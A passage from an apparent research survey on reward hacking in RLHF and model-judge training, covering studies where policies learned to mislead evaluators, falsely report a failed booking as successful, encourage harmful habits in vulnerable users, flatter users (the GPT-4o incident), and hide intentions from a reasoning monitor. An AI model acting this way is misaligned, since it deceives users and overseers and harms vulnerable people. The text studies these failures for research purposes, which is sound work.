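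Gemini 3 Pro compared answers from CARE's 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4.1's reference answers. In three separate runs, the policy's win rate rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300. With fixed rubrics, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. The CARE policy's win rate also rose steadily, from 16% to 69%, against a model that had played no part in training.

The most useful result is that reviewers agreed with the judge's exploit detections much less often when the references were removed. Two frontier models reviewed the detections, and both agreed with 95.2% of them with references and 65.3% without them. Agreement among human reviewers, who checked 200 cases, fell by nearly as much, from 99.1% to 67.1%.

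Those mistakes had consequences, as a simplified version of CARE that only repaired exploits shows:

| Reward | InfoBench | FollowBench consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Repairs with references | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Repairs without references | 77.4 | 2.57 |

On both benchmarks, which measure how well a model follows instructions, repairs made without references did worse than no repairs. On a third benchmark, Arena-Hard, they did better than fixed rubrics. A false alarm is especially harmful in this design because it can reduce the reward for a good answer to zero.

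The judge was ten times the size of the policy in both versions, so size alone didn't make it reliable. It also needed an example of an honest answer, which GPT-4.1 can supply for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Developers training the strongest available model have no stronger model to supply one, so they would need people or some other source of correct answers.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to write long research reports, also adds criteria during training. According to Li and colleagues, the method compares the policy's answers to the same question and derives new criteria from the differences. This can catch a flaw only if some of the answers avoid it.

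Li and colleagues argue that comparisons without a reference also pick up differences unrelated to quality. They tested a similar method, which compares the current policy's outputs with those of a reference policy. When training started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, this method scored 80.4 on InfoBench, against 83.3 for fixed rubrics, but it outscored fixed rubrics on Arena-Hard. They didn't include DR Tulu in the comparison, so these results are only indirect evidence about it.

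### Refreshing a video reward without labels

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) updated a reward model at every step, without anyone looking for exploits. The policy was Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The reward model scores the compressed, noisy data from which the generator builds a video, which avoids the computation needed to produce finished frames. Exploitation set in quickly in one run with a fixed reward, where the videos began to blur by step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

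In each round, the CoRe method updates the reward model about ten times on fresh samples from the generator, then updates the generator once. The reward model learns to score a preferred real video above both a less-preferred real video and a generated one. No labeler judges the new samples, because the method assumes that the preferred real video is better than whatever the generator has just made.

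Assuming that real videos are better than generated ones removes much of the need for a labeler. If the generator finds a strange kind of video that scores well, the next update automatically lowers the score for such videos. But the same update also lowers the scores of good generated videos, and the reward model can never learn that the generator has done better than its examples. Comparing real videos with each other is meant to keep the reward model from learning only to tell real from fake.

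Continually updating the reward model didn't prevent collapse by itself. When Su and colleagues did so without two of CoRe's safeguards, the share of test videos with noticeable motion rose from 68% to as much as 90%, then fell below 20%. The generator had learned to produce nearly still videos, which score well on measures of frame-to-frame consistency.

Part of the trouble was that the generator was supposed to reach a score of 0.9, but the refreshed reward model gave both real and generated videos about 0.55. Because the generator couldn't reach the target, training kept pushing it on every step. CoRe instead uses the score of the matching real video as the target and stops pushing once the generated video reaches it, which happened on 44% of steps. The other safeguard keeps the internal features of generated videos close to those of the real ones.

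With both safeguards, the run stayed stable through step 600 and averaged 84.05 on six quality measures, up from 81.38 before training. The gain is less certain than the stability, because two similar runs in the appendix averaged only about 81.0 and 81.4 at step 600. The measures are also all automatic, and such measures can mislead. In the case of the still videos, some of them improved as the videos got worse.

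### Whether exploits become better hidden

In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that in all such systems, the policy and its evaluator may develop shared blind spots if they adapt to each other without outside grounding. Exploitation would then continue in a form that the updated evaluator can't detect. As remedies, they suggest human preference data from outside the loop or an evaluator that actively searches for the policy's exploits.

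Baker and colleagues studied models that exploited coding tasks. A monitor that read the models' reasoning was good at detecting the exploits. When the researchers added the monitor to the training reward, the models learned to keep their intentions out of their reasoning and continued to exploit the tasks.

The survey also says that co-adaptation "often" ends in shared blind spots, citing Baker and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues' simulation gives little support for this claim, because its labeler was correct by definition and so had no blind spots.

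The systems above provide a better test, because they differ in what grounds the reward and in who measured the outcome:

| System | What identifies bad outputs | Advantage over the policy | What measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Answer key and rule checker | Has the answer | Benchmarks with known answers |
| Dynalize | GLM 5.2 | Reads many outputs together | GLM 5.2; two other models for counseling |
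| CARE | 72-billion-parameter judge | Larger, with a reference answer | Gemini 3 Pro and public benchmarks |
| CoRe | Comparison with preferred real videos | Has real examples | Automatic video measures |

These results support the survey's view that rewards need grounding. CARE's repairs hurt performance on two benchmarks when the judge had no reference answers, and the refreshed video reward collapsed without grounding in real videos. Cooper had the strongest grounding and showed no sign of collapse.

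These cases give weaker support to the claim about hiding. The video generator's failure was obvious because the videos had stopped moving. The series of five overlapping penalties in the counseling run comes closest to hiding, but it has a more ordinary explanation. With CARE, graders outside the training loop found that quality kept improving for 300 steps, which is hard to reconcile with an exploit that had merely become invisible to the training judge.

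Still, most of these evaluations would have missed a well-hidden exploit. GLM 5.2, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all graded the counseling by reading the same transcripts. If the policy had learned to give confident but wrong advice, with errors only a clinician would notice, all three could have approved it, and their agreement would have looked like evidence that the advice was sound.

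## When fresh human feedback rewards the exploit

Labelers may approve a bad output because they lack the skill, time or information to tell that it is bad, or because they recognize what it is and like it anyway, as when someone gives a thumbs-up to flattery. In both cases H is above R*, and fresh labels train the reward model to score the output highly. The summarizers that learned to copy whole sentences may have been an early case, if their labelers were too hurried to check accuracy except by looking for copied sentences.

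### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved models' wrong answers before and after RLHF. They used two tasks with known solutions. For reading comprehension, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. For programming, a coding model of the same size wrote Python solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

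The researchers trained the reading policy against two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific model was trained on people's earlier judgments of answers and arguments, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. There weren't enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitates how people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and their verdicts correlated with the two-test reward almost as well (0.59) as with each other's (0.63).

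In the main study, 35 Upwork freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for accurate judgments. They judged outputs from each policy before and after training, on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing which version had produced an output.

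| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the increase.

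Carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' errors either. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The share of individual evaluators who got worse ranged from 71% with the task-specific reward to 90% in programming. The difference was in the outputs. The reading policy's arguments became more consistent, and its invented or selective evidence became more persuasive. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

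As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on the true reward. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the flawed rewards. So reinforcement learning alone doesn't make wrong answers convincing. The control for the reading task is somewhat weak, though, because its reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the policy gained nothing by improving its arguments. Evaluators often found those arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

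### What relabeling would have supplied

The study never retrained a reward model on the new outputs, so the effect of a second round can only be inferred. Suppose the same evaluators had labeled 100 of the wrong answers that the policy gave after training with the task-specific reward. At a false positive rate of 65.1%, they would have marked about 65 as right and 35 as wrong. For 100 wrong answers from before training, they would have marked about 41 as right.

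The reward model learns from the difference between labels on right and wrong answers, so how often right answers are approved also matters. If half the policy's answers are correct, about what guessing between two options would give, the published error rates imply roughly the following.

| Reading policy | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | 41% |
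| After training, task-specific reward | 48% | 65% |
| After training, general reward | 74% | 70% |

These estimates are rough because they apply the false positive rate from a subset of questions to all wrong answers. But an error rate of 58.5% on a yes-or-no judgment is worse than chance. Labels collected after training with the task-specific reward would, on average, have led a reward model to favor wrong answers, whereas labels from before training would have led it to favor right ones. With the general reward, labels collected after training would have carried almost no information about correctness.

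Relabeling would still have had some effect, because the evaluators caught about 35 of the 100 wrong answers. If those 35 shared a visible fault, such as a quotation that isn't in the passage, a retrained reward model with access to the passage could learn to penalize it. The policy would then move toward the kinds of argument in the other 65. In the worked example, the unrecognized exploit spread the same way once relabeling had removed its competitors.

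Developers who reread the outputs might not notice the exploit, since they are as open to persuasion as the evaluators. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the policy's internal activations. Their method works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own policy.

### A dispute about the training set-up

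*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes its training as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the set-up may account for much of the result. They had planned to build on the work but grew suspicious when their own copies of the reading policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

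The code cut each passage from about 5,000 tokens to its first few hundred. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 89% lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward models never saw the passage. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, the policy could increase its reward mainly by writing more persuasively. In programming, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

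Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. This time both models saw the whole passage, a newer Llama model replaced Llama 2, and the policy reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, although an appendix gives 36% to 70%. In a further run, they cut the passages as before but kept the newer model and the changed prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

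That last result suggests that the original finding is fragile, since a newer model or more careful prompts were enough to remove it. But it also undermines the critics' claim that the missing text was entirely responsible, because the exploitation disappeared while the text was still missing. The critics didn't test the newer model and the more careful prompts separately.

The critics also didn't repeat the human study. The policy is right 72% of the time, but nobody has measured how convincing its wrong answers are. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect in programming.

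The original researchers say the flawed reward models were part of the design, in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with the forum version of their critique. They explain that a reward model without the passage was meant to represent people who don't have time to check a long article. They also say that they never prompted or trained the policy to deceive, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. This is a fair defense of studying weak supervision, but the evaluators in the study did have the passage, so the reward model was weaker than the people it represented. The original paper also doesn't mention the cuts.

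The human measurements hold up better against the criticism than the claim about standard training does. Evaluators with the full passage approved most of the policy's wrong answers, regardless of what the policy had read. This is good evidence that fresh labels can favor an exploit once a policy has learned it, but much weaker evidence that a policy able to find the right answers would learn the exploit in the first place.

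### Users who can't see the fault and users who like it

Carroll and his fellow critics consider feedback from users riskier than feedback from paid labelers. He had earlier co-led a study of user feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected new feedback in every round, so their experiment tests repeated relabeling more directly than the one by Wen and colleagues.

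In each round, the current policy talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave some conversations a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the policy on those ratings with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that makes approved outputs more likely and disapproved ones less likely. This method needs no separate reward model, so there was none to correct. The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the tests.

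In one setting, the policy tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give negative feedback when the policy mentioned it. The policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to cast doubt on the trip, and users approved because they did not know the booking had failed.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, and rewarded it for encouraging them. These users could see the encouragement and liked it. The policy learned to encourage them within a few rounds, and the behavior grew more extreme with further training. Users who asked political questions rewarded agreement, and the policy came to agree with even extreme views.

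The experiment shows the effect of repeatedly training on these preferences, but not how common they are, because the researchers wrote them into the simulation. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one small model.

### Singling out a few users

Most people would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging a harmful habit. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some users rewarded this, while the rest gave sensible feedback. Each conversation included background suggesting whether the user was easily led or independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful habits and to behave properly with everyone else. It did the same when the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

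The closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty helps explain why having few vulnerable users does so little to prevent the exploit. It sets the answer probabilities separately for each prompt, and here the prompt includes what the policy knows about the user. Sensible feedback from the other 98% of users doesn't contradict the vulnerable users' feedback because it concerns different prompts. With fewer vulnerable users, the policy has fewer examples to learn from, but the same answers still earn the most approval from them.

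The behavior is harder to find when only 2% of users are vulnerable. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Models trained with this share of vulnerable users also scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Paid labelers are safer in this respect because a policy usually has no information about who will judge its output, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among labelers. Williams and colleagues note that labelers who chat with the model themselves, as the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 project did, are an exception because their messages can reveal something about them.

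### What the attempted repairs did

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety data into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had fixed the problem.

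They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, as well as a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the policy still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that passed. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from falsely claiming success. The policy instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at catching and users would find harder to notice.

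Some of that steering had already appeared without the filter. Removing the lie made steering the better remaining way to earn approval. This is clearer evidence than the counseling experiment's overlapping penalties that a repair can favor subtler exploits, because here the researchers tracked both behaviors with and without the repair.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Something similar happened in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, that made it noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

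The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT users. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The user feedback probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

A small calculation shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below an honest one, and user feedback scores it 0.3 points above. A weighted average of the two favors the flattering answer once user feedback has more than 40% of the weight. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used. Its explanation came after the event, and it published no experiment that isolates the effect of user feedback.

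Before release, OpenAI's model did well on the usual evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on much the same kind of approval, from much the same people, as the new reward. Another round of thumbs-up data would have had the same weakness. OpenAI instead restored the earlier model. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block a release over behavior problems even when the user trial looked good.

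### Telling the two kinds of labeler apart

Both kinds of labeler give bad outputs the same approving label, so a reward model can't distinguish between them. Developers can do so by revealing the fault and asking the labeler to judge again. A user who learns that the booking failed will withdraw the thumbs-up, but one who wanted encouragement for a harmful habit may still approve after the harm is pointed out.

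If the label changes, the labeler needed more information, which developers can supply with extra time, better tools or a more thorough check on some of the outputs. Sometimes they only need to collect the feedback later. For example, a traveler who is falsely told that a ticket exists would rate that claim highly during the chat but poorly after the trip, having found out the truth at the airport.

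If more information doesn't change the label, the developers and the labeler disagree about what a good output is, and the developers have to get labels from someone else or ask a different question. It isn't always obvious whether developers should overrule users, who often know better than a company what they want from a chatbot. The case for overruling them is strongest when they would later regret what they approved.

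Flattery often combines the two problems. Someone who shows a chatbot a weak business plan can see that the reply is full of praise, and enjoys it, but may not know that the plan is weak. Telling such users that their plans are weak would change only some of their verdicts on the replies.

### Using weak labels to repair the training data

A weak labeler may be the best one available to developers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, asked how such a labeler can still be useful. They simulated one with small language models, which wrote example answers and chose between pairs of answers for a larger model. The tasks were grade-school math, database queries and following instructions safely.

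Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the larger model to imitate examples, worked fairly well. A 7- or 70-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller model's flawed answers did better than the smaller model, but much worse than it would have if trained on correct answers. The researchers then tried to improve it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In each round, they sampled new pairs of answers from the current policy and had the weak labeler compare them.

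Despite these fresh labels, DPO brought little or no improvement over supervised fine-tuning, and sometimes made the model worse. In math, the same procedure improved the model when the comparisons came from a program that had access to the correct answers, so the problem was evidently the labels rather than the training loop.

The KL penalty couldn't solve the problem, and only a narrow range of intermediate settings gave any improvement. A weak penalty let the policy overoptimize the labeler's mistakes, while a strong one kept it too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors it had copied from the flawed examples.

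Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to correct the examples instead, a method they call iterative label refinement:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it did not train on.
3. Show the labeler the existing example and the new answer to the same prompt, and ask which is better.
4. Replace the example if the labeler prefers the new answer, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the choices made most confidently.
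5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised examples, then repeat.

The split matters because a model would tend to repeat memorized mistakes on prompts from its own training data. The labeler also matters, since performance fell when the researchers replaced examples without asking for comparisons.

A short derivation shows how weak the labeler can be. Suppose a share p of the examples and the same share of the new answers are correct, independently of each other. When exactly one of the two is correct, the labeler picks it with probability s. If the limit on replacements is ignored, one round changes the share of correct examples by

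p(1 − p)(2s − 1)

This is positive whenever s is above one half. With p = 40% and s = 60%, the share rises to 44.8%. If the new answers are more accurate than the examples, as often happens, it can be positive even when s is slightly below one half.

DPO also receives mostly correct comparisons when s is 60%, so refinement's advantage must come from how each method uses the wrong ones. In refinement, a wrong choice adds one bad example to the dataset, which the next model imitates along with thousands of others. In DPO, a pattern of wrong choices pushes the policy in one direction, and it can move well past anything the labeler has seen. Refinement also trains each round's model from scratch, so the model doesn't directly inherit the previous one's faults, although faults in the revised examples remain.

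Refinement beat DPO in all four simulated comparisons. It also did better in a small study with people, who had one to two minutes to write each example and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two answers. The comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable despite the time limit, so the study tests the effect of bad examples more than the effect of bad judgment. Participants accepted fewer of the model's answers in the second round. Ye and colleagues suggest the answers may have become too complex to judge quickly, or the model may no longer have been producing better ones.

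They tested only DPO, so it is unclear whether RLHF with a separate reward model would fail in the same way. They also didn't track how any particular exploit spread. If the labeler always prefers answers containing an exploit, refinement should slow its spread but not stop it. An exploit in 1% of both the examples and the new answers would reach about 2% after one round, since either source can supply it. If each new model reproduces the exploit as often as its examples contain it, the share passes 40% after six rounds, even with the 15% limit. In the worked example, reinforcement learning raised an exploit's share from 1% to 38% with a single relabeling.

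The condition on s also excludes the labelers who worry people most. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators on the reading task were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. They judged single answers and might have done better comparing two side by side. But if their error rate were the same when choosing between a right and a wrong answer, s would be about 41.5%, and each round of refinement would make the examples worse.

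## Training directly against a model judge

Once retraining makes a reward model score every output exactly as its labeler does, training a policy against the reward model is the same as training it against the labeler directly. An experiment that uses a fixed judge as the reward therefore shows roughly where repeated retraining would lead if the labeler never improves.

The match is only rough. In the design that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, every round restarted from the supervised model, while a run against a fixed judge continues from the current policy. A small reward model may also be unable to learn some of the labeler's odder mistakes, which would leave the policy less to exploit. The KL penalty probably matters most. In the worked example, the unrecognized exploit ended at between 2% and 97% of outputs, depending on β. Two of the four studies below mostly trained without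 a penalty, so they show what a judge's mistakes allow under stronger optimization than a cautious developer would apply.

### Small judges on school math

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After brief imitation training, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 61%. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and only one was smaller than the policy it judged. Each judge read the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the policy's reward was the judge's confidence that the final answer was right. Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four runs each and no KL penalty.

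The judges accepted more and more of the policies' held-out answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this. Yet no pairing raised held-out accuracy by more than 4 points, and under the weaker judges accuracy fell. These are the results for the smaller policy, which started at 33%:

| Judge | Judge's accuracy at the start (AUC) | False positive rate, start → late in training | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
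|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% |

AUC is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing.

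The accepted wrong answers look like ordinary student mistakes. In one, the policy correctly works out that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but then gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave this solution a score of 0.82 out of 1. Of 220 accepted wrong answers that Wang and an AI agent read, 127 failed because the calculation was badly planned and 54 because of arithmetic slips. In nearly every pairing, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so extra length doesn't explain why the judges accepted them. These are pure examples of unrecognized exploits, since the judge reads the whole solution and approves it.

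Wang repeated the recipe with the correct answers as the reward to check whether it could teach anything. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat results may be due more to the short training than to the judges. But rewarding correct answers didn't make the smaller policy worse, so the recipe didn't cause its fall from 33% to 2% under the OLMo-2 1B judge.

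Accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, which would have reassured developers for a while. For the smaller policy, it rose from about 22% to as much as 47%. Wang examined four of these 11 pairings and found that the policy had mostly become less random. Its samples came to match the answer it already gave with sampling turned off, and that answer was right about as often as before.

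Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the rise in the judge's false positive rate during training, divided by the largest rise possible. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between depth and the judge's starting AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the pairings as independent when many share a judge or a policy. Within each family, the larger judge was exploited less, but size predicted exploitation poorly across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with false positive rates of 47%, 76% and 89%.

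Even the best of these judges accepted nearly half of the wrong answers by the end. The judges were also very basic, answering Yes or No without reasoning first.

### A model that grades its own answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used the same word problems but had one model act as both policy and judge. The main experiments used Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using a format with little space for reasoning.

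On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

Zhou reports no step in which the judge learned from labels on the new answers, so this is not a retraining loop, even though it runs in rounds. The paper also doesn't specify whether the judge's weights changed along with the policy's. This matters little, because a frozen copy of the original judge showed a similar effect. Its false positive rate rose from 65% to 89% on a smaller set of problems, so the answers had become more convincing.

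A simple identity limits how large the gap can get. Write a for the policy's accuracy, FPR for the judge's false positive rate and FNR for the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

pass rate − a = (1 − a) · FPR − a · FNR ≤ 1 − a

When a policy is right 20% of the time, the gap can be at most 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason at length before answering, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was 9 points. So a policy that already does a task well can't gain much by fooling its judge. It can gain the most on tasks it usually fails, which are often the ones developers most want it to learn.

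Other judges were fooled too. Zhou had them grade the same policy's wrong answers before and after training:

| Judge | False positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

Using the strict panel as the reward raised the panel's false positive rate from 41% to 73%. The rate for Qwen3 14B, which was not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%. These results strengthen the earlier doubt about the counseling experiment, where two outside models agreed with the training judge but could have shared its mistakes.

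### Runs that stayed clean

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, using five random seeds. The pass rate started at about 65% in all five runs. It rose to 81–86% in three runs and ended at 60% and 64% in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24% throughout. In the three runs where the pass rate rose, the judge's false positive rate also rose, from 54% to at least 75%, and the answers grew so long that at least 40% hit the length limit.

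The clean runs and the inflated ones differed only by chance, so a developer who tried this procedure once could easily have concluded that it was safe. Likewise, a round of the retraining loop may show no visible exploitation only because the policy didn't happen to find the exploit.

### Solving the problem before grading

Zhou cut the same judge's false positive rate to 1.2% by requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing, even though the policy's answer was still in the prompt. Merely telling the judge to work out the answer for itself, and to reject when uncertain, left the rate at 72%. The judge had apparently been following the policy's solution instead of solving the problem.

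A stricter version hides the policy's answer until the judge has committed to its own, then accepts only an exact match. Such a judge can approve a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. When Zhou used this as the training reward for the Qwen policy, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three seeds. With the Gemma policy, the false positive rate stayed near 0.5% on the same three seeds used in the ordinary set-up, though one of those seeds had not led to exploitation there either.

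Neither policy's accuracy rose. The new reward stopped the policy from learning to deceive the judge, but the policy learned little about arithmetic in two short rounds.

The judge's weights stayed the same, but its verdict H moved much closer to R*. This was possible because the judge had an advantage over the policy. Qwen3 4B solved 93% of these problems when allowed to reason, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, was right about 20% of the time. The method backfired when the judge lacked that advantage. Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs for each programming problem. Making the judge commit to its own solution first shrank the gap between apparent and true success from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that can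 be matched exactly, which rules out most of what people ask chatbots for.

### A weak and a strong grader for medical answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on open-ended questions in medicine and science, with a small KL penalty. A grader scored each answer against a rubric, as in CARE, but some criteria carried more weight than others. The researchers compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the results but did not contribute to the reward.

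Before training, the two graders seemed to perform fairly similarly. They scored 76 and 80 out of 100 on a separate set of answers that medical experts had marked, using a measure that weights passes and failures equally. The panel also scored about 80.

The weak and strong graders behaved very differently as rewards. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria the grader had just begun to give credit for and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. By late in the weak medical run, most of the new credit was undeserved, and a reward model retrained on that grader's latest labels would have learned from it.

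The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often. Both graders gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without making it, or mentioned the right topic without the required fact. The mix of these errors barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have led the graders to make more of the same errors rather than new kinds.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, gives a check from outside the training data. GPT-4.1 did the grading:

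| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (19% according to the paper's table, although the paper reports 25%). The other policy peaked at step 350 and then stayed roughly level, although the main text describes it as improving to the end. Each curve comes from a single run, so small differences between checkpoints mean little. The policy trained with the weak grader still ended better than it started, and stopping at step 200 would have kept nearly all of the benefit that grader could provide.

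The training reward didn't show when to stop, since it kept rising to the end or very near it. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal in the policy's probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers became when they removed the criteria. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

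### Correct grading of the wrong list

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers. For the medical policy trained with the strong grader, panel models that used the criteria preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts. When the same models judged without the criteria, they preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the original's. On a scale of 1 to 7, they scored about 1.1 points higher for completeness but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

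Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because the rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer includes, but listing every way an answer can be padded or subtly wrong is nearly impossible. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and no one has yet run the obvious test of reweighting the criteria and training again.

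The HealthBench scores need some caution because HealthBench also relies mainly on criteria for what an answer should include. When the panel compared answers to HealthBench prompts without using the criteria, it rated the trained policy slightly below the original model overall, at 4.41 against 4.64. So the strong grader's curve shows that the policy learned to meet medical criteria in general, which isn't quite the same as giving better advice. Adding criteria during training, as some systems described earlier do, would help only if somebody noticed what was missing.

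### Judges that reason before scoring

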